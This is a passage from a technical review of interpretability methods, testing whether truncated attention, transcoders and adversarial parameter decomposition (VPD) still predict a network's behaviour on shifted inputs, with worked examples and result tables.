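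The best evidence that autoencoders find something later layers use comes from the Anthropic study. The researchers grouped their autoencoder's features by how sharply the Jacobian lens picks out particular words from them, then measured how strongly the next MLP amplifies each group. The top 1% had the highest gain, which exceeded even that of the lens vectors in the earlier part of the middle layers. The bottom half were amplified little more than random directions. The researchers suggest that the top features may be closer than the lens vectors to the directions the model computes with, because a feature doesn't have to correspond to a single word. Choosing features with the lens probably favours directions that later layers amplify, so the comparison isn't entirely independent. Running the same test on the frozen autoencoders would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

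## Whether a simplified model predicts the original on new inputs

Most of the experiments above tested a description on the same kind of input that researchers had used to build it. A stricter test is to replace part of a network with its simplified version and compare the two networks on inputs of a new kind. If $f$ is the original, $g$ is the simplified network and $D$ is a set of inputs, their agreement is

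$$A(D) = \Pr_{x \in D}\left[\,g(x) = f(x)\,\right]$$

A simplified model should reproduce the original's answers, right or wrong, so one that outperforms the original also fails the test. If the simplified model captures the mechanism, it should still agree closely with the original when the inputs change. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that good test inputs preserve the supposed mechanism but break shortcuts that could have given the same answers.

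### Nested brackets

The clearest results come from small models. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The first attention layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seems to attend to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

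Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. The attention score between two positions is the product of a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, each a list of 32 numbers. They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found their singular directions $v_m$, and kept only the first $r$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m=1}^{32} (v_m \cdot q_i)(v_m \cdot k_j) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \sum_{m=1}^{r} (v_m \cdot q_i)(v_m \cdot k_j)$$

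With four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unseen patterns, agreement fell considerably, although the original was still almost always right. The strings with familiar patterns were also shorter, with at most 30 brackets, so length could have explained the drop. However, a separate test on unseen patterns of similar length also found a gap between the two models.

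The original model closed about 75% of brackets correctly in strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version with eight directions did worse, especially at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At depths seen in training, the two models made similar mistakes, usually attending to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. After $n$ brackets, the depth is odd exactly when $n$ is odd, and the third singular direction separates odd depths from even ones. A few directions are therefore enough to rule out half of the wrong depths, but distinguishing depth 4 from depth 6 requires finer information. Beyond depth ten, the two models made different mistakes, so the simplified model could explain some of the original's errors at depths seen in training but not at greater depths.

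Fitting on shallow strings could cause this. Suppose one direction separates depth 11 from depth 13, and the values along it are close to zero at depths up to ten. The training strings hardly vary along that direction, so SVD ranks it near the bottom. Once it is removed, brackets at depths 11 and 13 get the same score and the head can't distinguish them. There is some sign of this in Friedman and colleagues' plots, where the deeper levels overlap in the leading directions, but they didn't identify the missing directions.

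### A simplification that does too well

They also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on any data. Attention normally spreads its weight over many positions, with more going to higher scores. One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest score. If the right bracket's score exceeds those of $n$ competitors by $\Delta$, ordinary attention gives it a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

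If the right bracket's attention score exceeds each competitor's by $\Delta = 3$, softmax gives it 80% of the attention when there are five competitors and 50% when there are twenty. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases.

One-hot attention matched the original closely on familiar strings and on unseen patterns. On deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the original, particularly where the original had given the right bracket the highest score but put too much weight elsewhere. Forecasts of the original's performance at new depths would therefore have been too high if based on the one-hot version and too low if based on the eight-direction version. Tests on familiar strings would have revealed little of either error. This is evidence against the pragmatic hope that descriptions that do equally well on current tests will do about equally well on new inputs, at least in models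 this small.

### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the truncation in somewhat larger models, with four layers of four heads, that predict the next character of a Java function. They simplified one head at a time and compared the simplified model with the original only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. It was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

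The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Predicting brackets and names requires the model to find something specific earlier in the text. One head stood out, apparently an induction head, the type that continues a repeated pattern. With only 16 of its 64 dimensions kept, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. A test on familiar data would have exposed much of this problem, since truncation already changed a quarter of those predictions in Java.

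A simplified model can still predict the original on new inputs. In a third task, the models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Friedman and colleagues found no gap when the test instructions combined "jump" with other words, although "jump" had appeared in training only on its own. Earlier work had found that models that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the training data would also capture it. Longer instructions produced a small gap. A low-rank description seems more likely to fail when new inputs depend on directions that barely varied in the training data.

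Fitting the directions on a wider range of inputs might therefore help, but PCA would still drop any direction whose variance stayed low. The experiments also simplified only one component at a time, and errors could accumulate in a larger circuit.

### Larger models

Tests on larger models are less direct. One simplification replaces all of a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Barez and colleagues report that the resulting model gives the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a broad collection of text. So a full replacement can fail even when the inputs are not deliberately shifted.

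Researchers usually work with a local version, which keeps the original's attention patterns for one prompt and adds a correction at each layer:

$$e_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell - \widehat{\text{MLP}}_\ell$$

where the second term is the transcoder's prediction. The local version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is true by construction. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, with the corrections doing all the work. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, an explanation drawn from a replacement model is in the first place an explanation of the replacement.

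Agreement without such corrections is better evidence, but researchers often measure it only on the prompts they are studying. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, reports 98.7% agreement between a small model and its replacement, and concludes from this that poor decomposition is not the reason for a missing circuit. The four-direction bracket model would have passed a similar check.

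Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, deliberately changed the inputs. They tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts meant to induce hallucinations. They blame a rotation: the directions in which activations are largest differ between the old and new text, while the dictionary still covers the old ones. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ project onto the leading directions of the new activations and of the dictionary, the mismatch is

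$$\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F$$

the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. To repair the dictionary, they rotated it towards the new directions and refitted it on about 2,000 activations from the new text. They then measured how much the model's loss changed when they replaced activations with reconstructions.

| Model and method | Change in loss, original dictionary | Change in loss, repaired dictionary |
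|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 0.020–0.047 | 0.001–0.017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 0.028–0.035 | 0.023–0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | 0.065 | 0.060 |

The repair removed most of the error in GPT-2 but much less in the larger models. The Llama figures cover only the hallucination prompts. These comparisons measure how much error a repair can remove on new text, not how much error the shift caused.

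The rotation can't be the whole explanation either. In GPT-2, rotating the dictionary until the mismatch was zero lowered a score for how much removing the top features affects the model's predictions, from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only after the refit. We would expect a failure like this if the largest directions aren't always the ones later layers use. A dictionary that has to be refit on the new text also no longer predicts what the model will do there.

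### Causal variables under a shift

The evidence is more encouraging for directions that researchers choose by their causal effects. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on altered prompts. They used distributed alignment search to locate a variable, such as whether a repeated name came first or second. For each new prompt, they copied the variable's value into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly, and checked whether those runs still gave the expected answer. If so, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

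The table compares this with two methods that don't require knowing the mechanism. One task is to complete a sentence about two people, and the other is to decide whether a price lies in a given range. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
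| Probe on the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Copying the causal variable | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best predictor on familiar price questions. When the currency changed, the probe was little better than guessing, while the causal method lost only a few points. The causal method did best in eight of ten such shifts across five tasks.

A correctness probe on the same activations fell from 0.96 to 0.69 when the currency changed, so knowing the variable's location was not enough to predict correctness reliably. Huang and colleagues also found representations in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Their method also requires running the model on the new prompt, so it tests whether a variable keeps its role but doesn't predict an answer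 from the prompt alone. Still, their results show that describing a model with a few directions can remain useful on new inputs when those directions carry a variable the model depends on.

### A transcoder that memorises

Truncation goes wrong by leaving out something the network uses. A transcoder can also add something the network doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a simple example. The layer to be explained computes the absolute value of each coordinate with a pair of ReLU units:

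$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most inputs have only a few nonzero coordinates, drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a penalty on active features recovers the layer's own units almost exactly.

Olah then made one input appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The transcoder learned a new feature that responds to $p$ and writes $p$ as its output:

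$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For instance, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature is active only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. On $p$ they add up to 3, so the feature's value is 1 and its output is exactly right. The layer has no unit for $p$ and processes it the same way as any other input.

The sparsity penalty explains why training favours this feature. A transcoder that copies the layer needs three active features to produce the first three coordinates of $p$, while the memorised feature does it alone. If each active feature costs $c$ and $p$ makes up a share $s$ of the data, memorising saves an average of

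$$(3 - 1)\,c\,s = 2cs$$

per input. This fits Olah's finding that the product of the two quantities, how often $p$ appears and how strongly training rewards sparsity, determines whether such features form.

The ordinary features now have to stay silent on $p$, or the output would be too large. In Olah's experiment they rotated away from it. One way to do this is to replace $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with

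$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 - 0.6\,x_3)$$

and change the other two in the same way. This still gives $x_1$ when only the first coordinate is present and positive, and other features can offset the errors it causes when $x_2$ or $x_3$ is negative. But on the input $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$, the layer's output is $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$ and the transcoder's is $(0.4, 0.4, 0, \dots)$. If active coordinates are rare, such pairs hardly ever occur in training and the error barely affects the average. On a new data set where they are common, the transcoder would be badly wrong.

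Language-model transcoders have less room to compute things differently from the original model than this might suggest, because each must predict one layer's output from that layer's input in a single step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. The absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still differ from the original layer in how it computes a step.

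### Comparing responses as well as outputs

On $p$, the layer and the transcoder give the same output, but they respond differently to a small change. If we raise $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1, the layer raises only $y_1$, whereas the memorised feature raises $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together. The Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, makes the difference visible. For the first three coordinates, it is

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

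A single active feature always gives a rank-one Jacobian, and no rank-one matrix can equal the one on the left, whatever we choose for $\lambda$ and $b$. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty for the mismatch to the transcoder's training:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing whole Jacobians is expensive for a real model, so Olah used an equivalent that needs only their effect on a random vector $v$:

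$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\|J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}\|Mv\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, and $K$ is 1. Other choices of $v$ change only the constant.

In the example above, the six off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so each appearance of $p$ adds 6 to the penalty and removes the loss from two active features. Memorising therefore stops reducing the total loss once the penalty's weight exceeds a third of the loss per active feature. In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the three ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

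A transcoder could partly get around the penalty. A ReLU's slope depends only on whether it is active, so a feature with large weights and a very negative bias can strongly affect the Jacobian while adding little to a penalty on total activation. Olah reduced this problem with a sparsity penalty that is closer to counting active features.

Even so, Olah would not aim for a perfect match in a real model. Under superposition, one feature may be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is present, all ten are active and each adds a rank-one piece to the Jacobian. Olah expects one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the other features those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would be reproducing interference from features that aren't present. This spectrum is a guess rather than a measurement.

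### Transcoders in language models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary note from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two Jacobians in an 18-layer language model by flattening them into lists and taking their cosine similarity. The similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew. They suggest that transcoders break computation into very specific pieces, such as a feature for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". A lookup table of such features can give the right sums, but its mechanism differs from the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, where a few neurons track the sum modulo several numbers.

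Their alternative replaces each MLP with a set of linear maps, of which only a few are active on any input. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, maps of rank 32 to 512 gave the best results. In the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the original Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. Part of this advantage comes from using Jacobians for the comparison, since a transcoder's Jacobian can't have a higher rank than its number of active features. But if the layer's response has a high rank, a few rank-one pieces can't describe it, even if they are readable.

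Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, identified which transcoder features account for the match. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Features that closely copy a single MLP neuron reached nearly the same value without the others, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The contrast between the two groups is more informative than the 0.3 itself, which is hard to judge because about 47 active features couldn't fully match a layer that writes to 2,560 dimensions. The contrast doesn't prove that the other features are artefacts, since Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only responses to very small changes, but those features also recurred less often between training runs.

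Keeping only the most active neurons and training a linear map to correct the layer's output reconstructed that output less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on what the model predicts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a compatible result from a test network whose true features are known. Its transcoder had an error of only 0.01, but the directions it wrote to had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones. The similarity was 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, so training on the layer's function helped but did not guarantee finding the true directions.

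### Several mechanisms can fit the same data

The bracket models and the absolute-value transcoder fail for the same reason, because different mechanisms can agree on familiar data. Full attention, attention reduced to four directions, and one-hot attention all close familiar brackets in nearly the same way. Similarly, three ordinary features and one memorised feature give the same output on $p$. Distinguishing between these mechanisms requires either testing new inputs or comparing how each mechanism responds to changes.

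Networks trained on the same task can also perform alike on familiar data but differ on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of one kind of bracket. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. Some then rejected new strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, while others accepted them, as a model that only counted would.

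A few one-layer models did neither, and judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it would be right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A description that fails on new inputs may therefore still have been right about the old ones, because the network itself may have switched to another mechanism.

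Correctly predicting what a model will do doesn't prove that we have found the mechanism either. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track violations of nesting in familiar strings. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, but ablating the heads showed that some types of head had been suppressing the rule instead of carrying it out. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already found readable but misleading attention patterns in models trained on bracket languages. Li and colleagues' result adds that such patterns can still predict which rule a model will follow.

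## Decomposing the weights and attacking the decomposition

A transcoder has its own weights, so it can reproduce a layer's output using a different computation. Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into pieces that add up to the original. In recent versions, each piece is a rank-one matrix, so a person may be able to label both the direction it reads and the direction it writes. Unlike SVD, which ranks its pieces by size, parameter decomposition looks for pieces that are each unnecessary for most inputs.

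### From attributions to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method in this line, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was a full set of weights for the network. On each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the top $k$, and trained the components so that those $k$ alone reproduced the output. A penalty also pushed the components towards low rank.

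*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this method. Each component takes as much memory as the network, so 10,000 components for a model with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. Researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, and the method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a bad estimate of the effect of removing a component.

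Their replacement splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces. A small trained function predicts which pieces an input needs, and training weakens the others by random amounts while requiring the output to stay the same. The new method recovered the known mechanisms of every toy network they tried, including two that were too hard for the older method. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) took a parallel approach, also tested mainly on toy networks.

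In May 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). They used their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, but not on its word embeddings.

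### How VPD works

VPD trains the pieces and a predictor of which pieces matter at the same time.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rank, which leaves room for superposition. A penalty keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

2. At each position in the text, predict a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it doesn't. The remainder always gets 0.

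3. Multiply each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is, while one with $g_c = 0$ can have any strength from zero to full.

4. Choose the numbers $r_c$ in two ways: at random, and by an attack that uses gradients to search for the combination that changes the model's predictions most.

5. Penalise the KL divergence between the original predictions and the predictions with the weakened pieces. Penalise large values of $g_c$ as well, since otherwise the predictor could call every piece needed.

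A rank-one piece can still do more than one job, because two unrelated computations sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece did one job for positive values along its reading direction and another for negative values. They therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions $s$ at which a piece is needed, roughly $s \log_2(1+s)$. The penalty is about 9,970 for one piece needed at 1,000 positions, but about 8,970 in total for two pieces needed at 500 positions each, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

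The predictor's dimensions imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It reads the whole text, including words after the position in question. Its choice of which pieces to keep can carry information about the answer. For example, if it detects that the model will output "her", it can keep only the pieces that promote "her". Bushnaq and colleagues found that training directly for reconstruction with only the needed pieces easily makes it almost perfect, and they don't count such a score as evidence that the decomposition is right.

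### Removable together and removable in any combination

Suppose that on some input, piece A raises the score of one word by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Change from the original score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | +5 |

When the effects of two pieces, A and B, cancel on an input, removing both leaves the score unchanged. If we only test removing all supposedly unneeded pieces at once, we could conclude that neither plays any part. VPD requires every combination of these removals to preserve the score. Removing A alone changes it, so the model needs both pieces on this input.

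Random removal would usually expose this pair. If we draw the two strengths independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the score typically changes by about 2. But random removal is much less likely to expose a hundred small cancellations that do damage only when the same side of each pair is missing, which is the reason for the attack.

The stricter condition also rules out lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, each producing exactly the right output for its text, with all the other pieces labeled as unneeded. It would reconstruct the training data perfectly without any reference to the model's internals. But under VPD the unneeded pieces can be restored at any strength, and their outputs would overwhelm the right one. Olah's transcoder, which gained a feature for one frequent input, had a smaller version of the same problem.

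Another advantage is that we should be able to combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one text and another set explains its answer to a second, the two sets together should still produce both answers. Without this property, explanations of single inputs may contradict one another when we combine them.

To test for lookup-like behaviour, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, so the number of active features grew with dictionary size. VPD's penalties evidently don't favour ever narrower pieces.

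### How much the pieces preserve

The main decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces. On average the model needed 205 at each position: 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth. That is few compared with the 18,432 pieces SVD would give for these 24 matrices. The second layer's attention query matrix had only 15 pieces in use, although its rank could be as high as 768.

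Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", another to the word "it", and several to the first characters of emoticons.

The loss depends a good deal on what happens to the supposedly unnecessary pieces. Every row below except the first leaves out the remainder $\Delta$.

| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
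| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with $g_c$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each piece multiplied by $g_c$ | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with $g_c$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Recovering 12% of pretraining compute means that the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small difference in loss near the end corresponds to a lot of compute. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19.

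The percentages probably overstate how well the decomposition performs. Midway through training, the original model still had a high learning rate, which usually keeps the loss higher than it would be in a run planned to end there, so a shorter run could probably reach a loss of 2.94 with less than 12% of the compute.

The loss is lower when the unneeded pieces stay on at random strengths than when they are all absent. The third and fourth rows would match if these pieces had no effect, so together they still contribute something. Training may explain part of the gap, because it constantly removed pieces partially but hardly ever removed them all at once.

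Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other work that reports such percentages. In that work, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered 10%. VPD recovers 8% to 27% with every layer decomposed, but on a far smaller model. The comparison also depends on how efficiently each original model used its training compute.

### What the attack finds

For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues started a new attack on a batch of 128 texts. The attack could change only the strengths of the remainder and of the pieces that the predictor had marked as unneeded.

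| Steps of attack | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the attack has found a combination of supposedly irrelevant changes that makes the model confidently wrong.

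Bushnaq and colleagues wouldn't want a decomposition to withstand every possible attack. Under superposition, the computations that an input doesn't use still add a little interference, which normally cancels out. If 10,000 unused pieces each shift a word's score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, drawing their strengths at random typically moves the score by about 0.3. An attack that removes only the pieces that lower the score raises it by 50. To survive that attack, the decomposition would have to count all 10,000 pieces as needed, although the model isn't using any of them in an ordinary sense.

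As a compromise for evaluation, they restrict the attack to a single value of $r_c$ per piece for the whole batch. The attack then has to rely on changes that do harm on many texts, and can't be tuned to the noise in one. They also suggest a practical standard: a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the changes someone might actually want to make, such as removing the pieces for biology while keeping other abilities. They haven't settled how much robustness that requires.

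This argument accounts for less of the failure than it might seem to. The attacks in the table were already restricted to choices shared across 128 texts, so noise peculiar to one input is unlikely to explain a divergence of 40.2. Some of the damage may come from the roughly 29,000 pieces that almost no input needs rather than from the ones the researchers interpret, but that would still be a defect in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible and call their current attack fairly primitive. A stronger attack could improve training, but it would probably also worsen the evaluation results.

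### Transcoders under the same conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output, when both used the same number of active elements. This held for three ways of counting active elements. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which gives it an advantage on a test of those predictions.

They therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too. When all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder can read either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table gives the increase in loss, with the transcoders' best result in the conditions they were trained for.

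| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its advantage when the objectives and conditions match. At a moderate level of sparsity, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 on original activations, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Transcoders did much worse under the other condition, apparently because they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, while VPD did about equally well under both. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss in the matched test as a tradeoff for faithfulness.

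That is a fair interpretation of the transcoders' failures, but VPD's stability is partly a result of training. VPD is trained on random subsets of matrices with random amounts of removal, which include conditions similar to both tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions might also be more stable. VPD was also trained on more data, about 13 billion tokens going by the stated batch sizes and steps, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. This difference makes the comparison less even, though more data might not improve the transcoders' loss much, since sparse autoencoders reconstruct well long before their features stabilize.

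To test readability, the researchers had a language model spot which of five texts didn't belong with the others. VPD's pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored values of $g_c$ below 0.1.

Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way were clearly more consistent across training runs than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method from different random starting points and matched every element with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for these transcoders. For VPD it was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, because a matrix matches well only if both of its directions do. Transcoders trained on the final predictions scored 0.35 to 0.44 for their directions, so the training objective seems to account for much of the difference.

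Untrained pieces have a similarity of only 0.01, so 0.28 is well above chance, but it is low for a method meant to find the network's own parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a family of equally faithful decompositions. If so, several descriptions can still fit equally well even when they are made of the network's own weights.

It also weakens one of their checks on feature splitting. They found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD run. But a piece with no match would also pass this check, and VPD's matches are generally poor. The flat count of pieces in use is better evidence against splitting.

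### Attention computations that span heads

The SVD of single heads in GPT-2 Small couldn't show whether parts of different heads belong to the same function. VPD can, because it decomposes the matrix that contains all of a layer's heads at once. A query piece $a$ has one reading direction $v_a$ for the whole layer and a writing vector with a separate section $u_a^{(n)}$ for each head $n$. Leaving out the usual scaling, the attention score that head $n$ gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is

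$$\sum_{a,b} (v_a \cdot h_i)\,\big(u_a^{(n)} \cdot R\, u_b^{(n)}\big)\,(v_b \cdot h_j)$$

where $a$ runs over query pieces, $b$ runs over key pieces, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Each pair of pieces makes its own contribution to the score in each head.

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly studied the second layer, which has six heads. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it a good deal. A single query piece and a single key piece seem responsible for this. Each is necessary at more than 96% of positions, and in several heads their combined contribution is largest at short distances. When the researchers ablated query pieces one at a time, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution removed that attention in every head that had a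 substantial amount of it.

The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at short distances in some heads and long distances in others. The query piece's effect therefore depends on the key piece it is paired with, so a label for either one alone would be incomplete.

The ablations are better evidence than the presence of a piece's weights in several heads, because VPD does nothing to keep a piece inside one head. But the ablations don't settle whether the previous-token behaviour is one computation or several. VPD separates computations mainly by finding inputs that need one but not the other. In the comments on the LessWrong post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter concedes in a reply that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits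 in a layer if all of them were in use at every position. Several heads could each have their own previous-token mechanism that is always active, and VPD might combine them into one pair of pieces.

The heads also seem to move different information, since the subspaces they read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. The model may use several heads because each can carry only 128 of the 768 dimensions, so together they can carry more of the previous token's information.

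Other behaviours are more local. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and it interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there", mostly in one head and weakly in another. It responds strongly to the verb in both "she is" and "it is", but the model usually needs it only for "it is", because "she" doesn't activate a matching key. Someone who looked only at the piece's activation would think it was equally important in both. The interaction also sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

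### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has a known role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left the reading direction $v$ of one piece alone and replaced its writing vector $u$ with a multiple of the output vector for the letter "o":

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - u v^\top - \alpha\, \frac{\gamma_{\text{o}}}{\|\gamma_{\text{o}}\|}\, v^\top$$

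The minus sign before $\alpha$ is there because this piece's value along $v$ is negative on emoticons. The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces, but mostly continues as usual after other colons.

They also trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to produce the same change with few side effects. Adapters trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit on tokens near the emoticons, but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, they did better on both. The researchers had picked a behaviour with unusually specific pieces and describe the example as cherry-picked. The manual edit required no training beyond the decomposition, which had used 13 billion tokens. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the piece to find training examples.

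Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds "real computational machinery". The edit does support the label for what the piece reads, because it could hardly be so selective if the piece were active in many other contexts. It is weaker evidence about what the piece writes, because the researchers overwrote the original writing vector, and any piece active in the right places could have carried the new one. The rank-one edits of facts had the same limitation.

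### Six pieces or 150

Single predictions give the clearest evidence on how many pieces a computation needs. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest pieces that keep "her" probable, first without an attack and then with one.

| Test | 6 pieces, found without an attack | 150 pieces, found with an attack |
|---|---|---|
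| Only the selected pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other pieces weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
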